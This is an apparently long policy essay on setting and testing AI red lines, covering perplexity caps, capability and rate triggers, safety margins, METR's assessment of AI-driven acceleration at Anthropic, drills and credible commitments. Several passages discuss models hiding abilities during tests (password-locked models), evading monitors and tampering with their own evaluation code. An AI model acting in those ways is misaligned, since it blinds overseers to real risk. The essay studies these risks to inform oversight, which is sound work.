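A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is roughly a year and a half of progress, with almost no change in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart.

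In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested this on 19 models with published weights. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, progress under a cap on perplexity would continue at about 52 per cent of its uncapped speed, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov warned that this pattern might not hold once a cap had made other improvements the only way forward. Halving the speed of progress would still be a considerable slowdown.

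Kaplan worries that companies would compensate with heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) added in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that these discoveries would accumulate unused, so a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could advance very quickly.

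Kaplan also objected that companies could game the measure. Under a cap, a company would want its perplexity to look high. In the four-token example, training the model to give the last token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.4 would raise perplexity from 2.24 to 10, though the model might be just as useful if that token rarely mattered. Larsen and colleagues imagined a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. They thought competent auditors would catch such a crude trick, but might struggle to say whether an unusual way of splitting text into tokens counted as cheating.

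The way a model splits text into tokens affects its perplexity even when everyone is honest. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 0.25, its perplexity per token is 4. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its perplexity per token is 2, though it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim observed that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity look lower. Ivanov's test corrected for this. Larsen and colleagues thought an independent body could fairly easily test every company's models on a shared set of texts.

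*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is.

Kaplan proposed replacing a single limit with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are more directly related to loss of control than perplexity is, but they are harder to measure. A model that can evade its monitors might hide the ability during a test, and a company may not know how fast its research would have gone without AI. Larsen and colleagues accepted most of the objections to a perplexity limit but still thought it would do more good than harm, as a first standard that others could improve.

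Perplexity may be more useful as the first in a series of tests than as a limit. Kaplan thinks that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most. A new low in perplexity is therefore a good reason to begin slower and more expensive tests. A high score is no reason to skip them, and a company that could never use one to avoid testing would gain much less by gaming the number.

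## Where should the line be set when nobody knows how fast AI will advance?

A cheap early test of perplexity or written biology helps only if it leaves enough time to build safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. How early the test must come depends on how fast AI improves, and well-informed people's forecasts of that speed differ by decades.

### Forecasts that move within months

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In a survey published in June 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In October the investor Nathan Benaich's yearly *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) compared the two in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* and complained that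 Benaich's report did not define AGI, which will make its prediction hard to grade. By the report's own count, two of its ten predictions from the year before came true, five partly came true and three failed.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They thought this the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

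By April, AI was progressing faster than Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had expected. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A leading company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. A company would do better with such AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

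A METR report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models changed their minds, and others reacted to it too. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, though many people remained sceptical.

The LEAP panel answered in April and May, before that report and before OpenAI's agents attacked outside organisations, so its median forecast may have changed since. The panel was also forecasting when AI would outperform experts at almost all desk work, and a company could automate its own research well before then. But someone who expects automated researchers in 2027 would probably not expect the rest of desk work to take another 23 years.

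### A date, a level or a rate

A date is the simplest trigger because everyone knows when it has arrived and nobody has to test a model. But suppose a legislature had read Kokotajlo's August forecast and required strict security from January 2029. If his November forecast is right, the rule would take effect more than a year after the arrival of the AI it was written for. If the LEAP panel is right, developers would bear the cost of that security for two decades before AGI arrives. Dates are better suited to tasks worth doing on any timeline, such as reviewing a policy or finishing a security upgrade.

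Most if-then commitments use a level of capability as the trigger, so they adjust to timelines automatically. But if progress is slow, the tests may be out of date by the time they matter, and if it is fast, a model may become dangerous so soon after crossing the line that the safeguards aren't ready.

AI capabilities can also pass both the red line and the dangerous level between two tests. The 2026 essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person about 87 hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. That is about seven times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours. If a company had set its line at a fifth of the dangerous level, its models could have gone from just under the line to well past the dangerous level in one step. The estimate is rough, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)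 warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The third kind of trigger is a rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the one in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. It is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power. A rate trigger suits recursive self-improvement because nobody has to know in advance which level of ability is dangerous.

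But an acceleration takes time to measure. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have been rising by about 14 points a year, and the measured gap between two models' scores can be off by nearly 3 points either way. After three months, normal progress would add 3.5 points and doubled progress 7, so the margins of error would overlap. After six months, the gains would be 7 and 14 points, which is a clear difference. But if the pace had doubled, AI would by then have made a year's worth of ordinary progress. In Anthropic's case, METR dated the acceleration to October 2025 and published its estimate in November 2026.

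A rate trigger can also miss a danger that arrives at a steady pace. AI might improve at the same speed for fifteen years and still end up able to guide a novice to a biological weapon. Or the trigger could fire on a harmless spurt after an unusually slow year. A company could avoid some of these failures by using all three kinds of trigger and acting on whichever is met first, but it would have more false alarms.

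### How far below the danger should the line sit?

A level trigger needs a safety margin, and its size follows from three numbers. Suppose ability doubles every d months, safeguards take L months to build, and the company tests its models every E months. In the worst case, a model crosses the line the day after a test. The company finds out E months later and needs another L months to build the safeguards. In those L + E months, ability doubles (L + E)/d times. To have the safeguards ready in time, the company must set the line at this fraction of the dangerous level:

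2^(−(L + E)/d)

If safeguards take six months and tests run every three, L + E is nine months. If ability doubles every four months, it will double 2.25 times before the safeguards are ready, so the line should be set at 21 per cent of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every two months, it will double 4.5 times, and the line should be set at 4.4 per cent.

The length of the tasks a model can complete is one possible measure of its ability. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when it can do a month's skilled work, or 160 hours, on its own. The line for starting work on safeguards would be at 34 hours if ability doubled every four months and at 7 hours if it doubled every two. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, would have passed the 7-hour line but not the 34-hour one. A company with such a model would already be late if ability were doubling every two months, and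 should start building the safeguards at once.

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had cut their estimates from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. A company that had assumed seven months would have drawn its line at 41 per cent of the dangerous level. If the true doubling time was four months, a model could have gone from that line to the dangerous level in about five months, and the safeguards would have arrived almost four months too late.

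The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant while the company builds its safeguards. If AI is speeding up AI research, the doubling time will shrink during those months, and the line should be lower still. The company should also halve the line if a test might understate a model's ability by half.

The company can also shorten L and E. If ability grows twice as fast, it can keep its line at 21 per cent by halving the nine months to four and a half, for example by testing monthly and building the safeguards in three and a half months. That may be easier than agreeing on a line at 4.4 per cent, which would catch many models that nobody thinks are close to dangerous.

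### Has the pace doubled?

The best evidence on the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models for the work. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

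METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, noted that METR's team was not unanimous and that the confidence interval does not account for the choice of which models to include.

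METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, so they largely have to trust METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR wrote that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the race the assessment was meant to inform.

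Staff impressions are weak evidence of how fast AI is advancing. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was little use for judging risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

Yet a twelvefold speedup in researchers' work could be consistent with only a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Cotra reasoned that models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.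 New ideas also get harder to find, which raises her estimate to about ten times. A rate trigger based on how fast staff feel they are working could therefore fire long before one based on how fast the models improve.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind. It also found that AI was automating parts of the work, with people still involved.

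Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, a looser meaning than AI doing the research alone. The two statements can both be true if AI's help has only made up for ideas getting harder to find, but they are harder to reconcile if it has sped up progress. Google has not published enough to show which is the case.

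METR and Google may also both be right, because they studied different companies. Both agree that people are still needed. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is evidence against full automation, but it gives little indication of how much AI speeds up a human team.

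The table applies each estimate to the earlier example, in which safeguards take six months, tests run every three months and the danger level is 160 hours. It assumes that task length normally doubles every four months and that its growth speeds up as much as the index's does.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Doubling time (months) | Line, as share of dangerous level | Line in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
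| Google, no significant acceleration | 1 | 4.0 | 21% | 34 |
| METR, low end | 1.3 | 3.1 | 13% | 21 |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 | 2.9 | 11% | 18 |
| METR, central estimate | 2 | 2.0 | 4.4% | 7 |
| METR, high end | 3 | 1.3 | 0.9% | 1.5 |

The line varies by a factor of 14 across METR's own range. A company might assume a doubling time of three months, midway between Google's figure and METR's central one, and so set the line at 12.5 per cent. It would then start building safeguards three months earlier than necessary if Google's figure is right, or finish them three months late if METR's is. The company should not simply take the midpoint, because these two mistakes are not equally serious.

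### Acting on weak evidence

Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm it would do, and e the share of that harm that acting now would prevent. Acting prevents an expected harm of p × e × H. If acting costs C, it is worthwhile when that product is greater than C, or when

p > C/(eH)

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the harm would be 50 units and the precaution would prevent half of it. The precaution is then worth taking if the chance of harm is above 1/(0.5 × 50), or 4 per cent. On these numbers, a company should choose the stricter line even if it thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that METR is right and Google's steady pace is wrong for it.

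Even when the harm is human extinction, a small probability doesn't justify every precaution, because C has to include the dangers that the precaution creates. Suppose a pause has a 1 per cent chance of letting a reckless rival cause the same harm. This adds 0.5 to C and raises the threshold to 6 per cent. If the harm is a thousand times larger, the rival's share of C grows in proportion, so the threshold settles at about 2 per cent instead of falling almost to zero. For the gravest harms, the case for a precaution depends on how much danger it removes compared with how much it adds.

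If a policy acts at 4 per cent, 24 out of 25 warnings at that level will be false alarms. Even if the policy is working perfectly, there is about a two-in-three chance that the first ten warnings will all be false, and by then most people would probably have stopped listening.

False alarms can change each term in the calculation. Staff who have evacuated needlessly several times respond more slowly, which lowers e, the share of the harm that acting now prevents. If e falls from a half to a quarter, the threshold doubles to 8 per cent. Each false alarm may also reduce trust, a loss written as K. The rule then becomes p > (C + K)/(eH + K). If K is 1 and e is still a half, the threshold is 7.7 per cent.

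They should also change p, because they show how unreliable the test is. Suppose 2 per cent of models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. A flagged model then has an 8.4 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is above the original 4 per cent threshold for acting. If experience shows that the test flags half of all harmless models, the chance falls to 3.5 per cent. Ignoring the same warning would then be reasonable, though improving the test would be better.

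False alarms are easier to bear when the first steps of an escalation ladder cause little disruption, because a smaller C lowers the threshold for taking those steps. A company should also say beforehand how many false alarms it expects. Otherwise people will see each one as proof that the rule doesn't work.

### Planning for a rising river

Planners in other fields have long had to make expensive decisions without reliable forecasts. In assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army, planners start from an existing plan and list what must be true for it to work. They then pick out the assumptions that the plan depends on most and that could plausibly fail. For each one, they choose signposts that would reveal the failure, actions that make it less likely, and hedges in case it happens anyway.

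An AI company's safety margin might depend on the assumption that AI ability doubles no faster than every four months. Two test results in a row above that trend could serve as a warning that the assumption is failing. The company could make that failure less likely by limiting how much of its research AI does, and hedge against it by building safeguards early.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, used similar ideas to map possible sequences of policy measures over time. Planners list the available measures and work out the conditions in which each would stop being good enough, called its tipping point. They then draw the possible sequences to show which later measures remain open after each choice. They begin with measures that keep several sequences open, and choose signposts that give enough warning to switch before a tipping point. Dutch water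 managers have used this approach to plan for rising seas and changing rivers.

London's flood defences show why the warning has to come so early. A storm surge in 1953 killed more than 300 people in England, and the Thames Barrier began operating in 1982, almost thirty years later. Because defences can take so long to build, the Environment Agency published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 without waiting for scientists to agree on how fast the sea would rise. The agency expected a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 but also tested its options against an extreme rise of 2.7 metres. The first steps were to maintain and improve the existing defences and protect land that later ones might need. Decisions about bigger projects, such as a new barrier, could wait.

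The agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, peak river flows and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. In its 2023 update it brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also set 2040 as the date for choosing the long-term replacement, which is to be in place by 2070. Those dates are triggers too, but the agency worked them out from a dangerous level and a lead time, and can change them when the indicators change.

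The same calculation applies to sea level, which rises much more steadily than AI advances. If the sea rises 4 millimetres a year, a 30-year project must start when the water is 12 centimetres below the dangerous level. If the rate doubles, the margin doubles to 24 centimetres, which is awkward but manageable. If AI's pace doubles, the line can fall from 21 per cent of the dangerous level to 4.4 per cent, and today's models may already be above it. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than sea level, because a model may do worse on a test than it could in practice.

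They therefore have more reason than London's planners to build defences before the indicators show a need for them. If a company has already built and tested its safeguards, L is close to zero, leaving only the three months between tests. It could then set the line at 35 per cent of the dangerous level, even if ability doubled every two months. It would have to pay for some safeguards years before it needed them, and perhaps for a few it never needed.

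## How can a red line be tested before it is needed?

Testing a red line means checking for three failures that can occur even if the line is set at the right level. The measurement may miss the danger, the company may ignore the result, or somebody may move the line as a model approaches it.

### Running the rule on the past

A backtest applies a rule to past events to see when it would have been triggered and what it would have required. Banks backtest their forecasts of trading losses. A bank that expects to lose more than a certain amount on one day in a hundred can count how often its losses exceeded that amount.

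The line at 34 hours of skilled work, for example, was meant to give the company six months to build safeguards before a model reached 160 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, would not have triggered it. Claude Mythos Preview, at about 87 hours, would have, but with ability doubling every four months, a model would have reached 160 hours only three and a half months later. The safeguards would have been two and a half months late because the company had assumed that ability would grow steadily, without a jump between models.

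Another kind of backtest uses the promises people would have made before they got used to today's AI. A 2025 proposal is to imagine the if-then commitment somebody might have written in 2020 and honour it now. A person in 2020 might well have promised to pause if an AI system seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done things that look very like this. Under the proposal, companies would pause even if a model only looked potentially dangerous, and the pause would last until safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards and the companies had put them in place.

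Writing in 2025 the promise one would have made in 2020 is a good way to notice how far standards have slipped, as they did at NASA before the *Challenger* launch. But the exercise is a poor measure of how well red lines work, because the writer already knows which milestones AI has passed. A fairer backtest would use only limits that people wrote down at the time.

Manheim's *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* (2026) comes closer to this. It lists commonly proposed red lines that Manheim thinks AI has already crossed, including helping novices make chemical weapons, acting independently online and copying itself without human help. Some early proposals treated independent action online as plainly off limits, but companies now sell AI that does it, and users can switch off the approval prompts. Manheim complains that everyone starts arguing about definitions only after a capability has arrived and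 companies have released it.

The replies to the post partly support this. Karl von Wendt, whose earlier essay Manheim had cited as a list of red lines, replied that he had never meant to define any and had only asked how people could decide when to stop. Another reader disputed the entry on chemical weapons, arguing that a chatbot cannot replace restricted ingredients, costly equipment and laboratory skill, and noting that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had spent about $30 million on its plant. Manheim estimated that the equipment would cost tens of thousands of dollars at most. The reader replied that this would buy enough poison for an assassination but not a massacre.

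They disagreed partly about chemistry and partly about the threshold, because nobody had specified whether the line concerned one death or thousands. Anthropic's written threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company said it focused mainly on biological risks such as pandemics. So for most of the inventory, a backtest can show which lines need rewriting before the next model arrives, but not whether they worked.

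Evaluators need a planted example to learn whether a test would catch a model that hides what it can do, because past events cannot show this. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which performed badly unless the prompt contained a secret password. A little further training on good answers often restored the hidden ability. A company could include such a model among those its evaluators test, without telling them, and see whether they find the ability. A model that hides an ability on its own initiative might be harder to unlock.

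### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Tests can also stop giving useful evidence as models improve. Anthropic had promised extra safeguards for any model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that the model had exceeded the limits on most of the automated tests meant to show that it was below this threshold. In one test, the limit was a 300-fold speedup of a piece of code, and the model achieved 427-fold. Because these tests were no longer informative, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

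The survey asked whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to its tools, would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do it already. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the system card's final count, none of the 16 believed the model could reach the threshold.

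One reader of Manheim's post called this "asymmetric scrutiny", because Anthropic did not go back to the eleven people who had said no, which was the convenient answer. If a company rechecks only the people who said yes, the number of yeses can fall but not rise. Anthropic had also not decided beforehand how many yeses would count as crossing the line, though it expected that a model above the threshold would get many.

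METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found further problems. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50 per cent, so someone who saw a 40 per cent chance would give the same answer as someone who saw none. One of the five people contacted had never directly answered the question, which made "none of the 16" inaccurate. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

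The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen people had all said no from the start, up to 17 per cent of the whole staff might still have disagreed.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Nobody had the evidence from use on the day of release. In its favour, Anthropic admitted that its case was weaker than for any earlier model. It also prepared the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required above the threshold, and the model already had the required level of security, so a wrong answer from the survey would have changed less than it might seem. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was correct but the process was "breaking down".

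The system card also warns that a model with dangerous goals could tamper with its own tests if it is used to debug the testing software. Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 this way under time pressure. Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case because it had found no sign of such goals in the model.

A company can prepare for a test that stops being useful by naming a replacement in the red line. If the replacement is a survey, the company should fix the wording, the sample and the number of "yes" answers that would trigger action before anyone has used the model. If it rechecks any respondent's answers, it should recheck everyone's.

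### Rehearsing a halt

A good measurement is of little use if no one acts on it. Kunal Singh and Stephen Casper traced 1,002 published findings from AI evaluations, 185 of which concerned a named company. According to their poster, only one of the 185 led to binding action by policymakers. In that case, Amazon reported a narrow jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model that worked by asking it to fix some code, and the US government had the model withdrawn for three weeks.

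One in 185 is about half of one per cent, but many of the findings are reassuring or trivial and call for no government action. The count of binding measures also leaves out voluntary steps by companies, such as delaying a release or repairing a safeguard, which many evaluations are meant to prompt. Still, the poster suggests that publishing a worrying result rarely makes a government act if nobody has agreed on a response.

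People can practise the response in a tabletop exercise, in which they play roles and talk through an invented crisis. One of the best documented for AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and leading AI companies. The teams choose what to research and which policies to adopt, and facilitators tell them what happens. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games played over four years. Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but then had trouble maintaining them. A sudden crisis or a lapse in cybersecurity could also change the course of a game.

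These findings are the impressions of people who ran the games, and the designers had already decided how dangerous racing would be. The games are better evidence about how people negotiate under pressure than about how AI will develop. They did not test any particular red line.

A company could test a red line by giving its executives the actual text and an ambiguous result, and telling them that a rival released a stronger model that morning. A facilitator would note every sentence that two people interpreted differently. The US cybersecurity agency CISA used exercises in a similar way in 2024, when officials and AI companies worked through security incidents involving AI. CISA drew on the exercises for a guide to sharing information about such incidents, though sharing information is easier than stopping work.

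A live drill goes further because it actually halts work. Suppose a red line gives a company 48 hours to halt the training of stronger models. An outside evaluator sends a mock result without warning, late on a Friday. The right person doesn't read it for 20 hours, the safety committee takes 16 hours to assemble and 6 to decide, and engineers take another 12 to find and stop every training run. The whole process takes 54 hours, so the company misses its deadline even though nobody refused to act. It could save most of the first 20 hours by having someone on call.

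The drill need not be expensive, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can stop a run for an hour without losing much work. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August 2026, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), so a large developer can evidently stop some of its work by choice.

Drills should also cover the safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, noted that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous content. Testers would probably have found the gap sooner if they had regularly sent mock dangerous requests through the live system.

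A drill cannot reproduce the pressure of a real halt. Managers have no reason to argue when they know that training will restart in an hour, but a real stop might make them miss a product launch. A company could make the drill more realistic by letting it delay an actual release by a few days, and it could record everyone who asks for an exception.

### When somebody wants the line moved

Some requests to move a line are reasonable. In one of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4.6, experts with doctorates used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important sign of danger. It lowered the figure to 1.8 after concluding with outside experts that this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. The experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors,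 so the change did not affect the result. But a later model whose users averaged three errors would cross only the old line. Anthropic published both figures, so readers can judge the change.

They had less information in August 2026, when Anthropic assessed whether AI had doubled its pace of progress, the level its policy treats as dramatic acceleration. Brinsa compared the public version of the company's risk report with what METR disclosed about the private one. According to the public version, AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

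In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By Brinsa's account, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In November, METR put the pace at about twice the earlier rate. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thought the evidence available by then showed that Anthropic had crossed the line.

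The public version sounded more reassuring than the private one, though nobody had to lie to make it so. When the estimate is 1.97 and the uncertainty is large, "not yet 2" is a defensible description of the central figure, but it hides a substantial chance that the true value has already reached 2. A red line could prevent this by requiring the company to publish the probability that it has crossed the threshold. Even if Anthropic had put that probability at 40 per cent, readers would have understood how close it was.

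The episode shows why an outside reviewer needs to see the private version. Review can also be slow, as METR published its findings almost three months after the report.

The terms of access also matter, because critics have less to find when a company discloses less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR had much wider access and controlled its own conclusions, though Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with disclosing a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

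### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have spent decades on a similar problem. A drug company wants its trial to succeed, but the trial may have to stop early if the drug is harming people. In large trials, researchers therefore set the stopping boundaries before they see any results, calculate how often those boundaries will lead to a mistake, and give the data to an independent board as they come in. The company usually does not see how treated and untreated patients compare while the trial is running.

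In 2002 such a board recommended that the Women's Health Initiative end its trial of hormone treatment in 16,608 American women about three years early. Breast cancer cases had crossed the boundary set for that harm, and the overall risks appeared to exceed the benefits.

Researchers running a drug trial decide in advance how many times to check the results, because each extra check is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If they test a useless drug once at the usual 5 per cent level, they have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it works. If they check five times during the trial and stop at the first apparent success, the chance rises to about 14 per cent. They can bring it back to 5 per cent by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

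Suppose 10 per cent of patients with some disease have a heart problem without treatment, and doctors would not accept a drug that raised this to 30 per cent. A trial of the drug has 20 patients, and the board will stop it if at least 4 of the first 10 have heart problems, or at least 5 of all 20. If the drug is harmless, the board has a 4.7 per cent chance of stopping by mistake. If the drug raises the rate to 30 per cent, the board has a 77 per cent chance of stopping. These chances are known before the first patient enrols, so anyone who finds a 23 per cent chance of missing such a drug too high can ask for a larger trial.

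Suppose the company persuades the board to raise both limits by one patient. This seemingly minor change lowers the chance of catching the dangerous drug from 77 per cent to 59. With the error rates written down, people can see how much protection they would lose by moving the line.

AI developers could use the same methods for trials in which novices attempt a simulated biological attack with a model's help. Suppose a model actually raises the novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, and the company may release it only if a trial rules out such a rise with 95 per cent confidence. The model has about a 5 per cent chance of passing one trial. If the company may run five separate trials and use only the result most favourable to release, the chance is about 23 per cent. The red line should therefore limit the number of trials or require the company to take every result into account.

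The method is much less useful for loss of control. Patients in a trial are similar enough that the first ten results help predict the next ten, whereas each new AI model may differ from the last in ways that matter. Nobody can calculate how often a boundary would miss an AI takeover, because the base rate of takeovers is unknown. Unlike a patient's heart, a model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour.

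Keeping results from the company is harder too. A drug company can wait for the board's verdict without knowing which patients are doing well. An AI company's staff use the model every day and will have a good idea of what it can do before any evaluator reports. They will also know what their rivals are doing. A drug trial's board can recommend stopping without worrying that a competitor will give the same patients a more dangerous drug, and a regulator can refuse to approve the product. An AI company can appoint an independent board, but it can also dismiss that board unless similar powers back it.

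## What makes others believe that a red line will be kept?

An AI company that can dismiss its own review board will have trouble convincing anyone that it will obey the board. Outsiders look for something that would stop the company from changing its mind, or at least penalize it for doing so. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly using examples from house sales, strikes and wars.

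### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, the buyer's refusal to go higher is not convincing. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with somebody else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse, and the seller can believe him.

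The seller can try to escape the bet by offering the person he made it with a small sum to cancel it. That person may well accept, since he collects nothing if the sale falls through. A promise binds best when whoever could release the promiser has no reason to do so. The prospect of a government fine does not bind an AI company very tightly if the same government wants the company's newest model for its army.

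The other side must also be able to see whether the promiser has kept its word. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. It had not said how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could tell whether it had raised or cut a country's aid. An AI company that promises to go "more slowly than we otherwise would" has the same problem, because outsiders can't tell how fast it would otherwise have gone.

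*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, or it can sink costs, by spending money now that it will not get back. Sinking costs shows that the government cares, but doesn't by itself make breaking the promise less attractive later.

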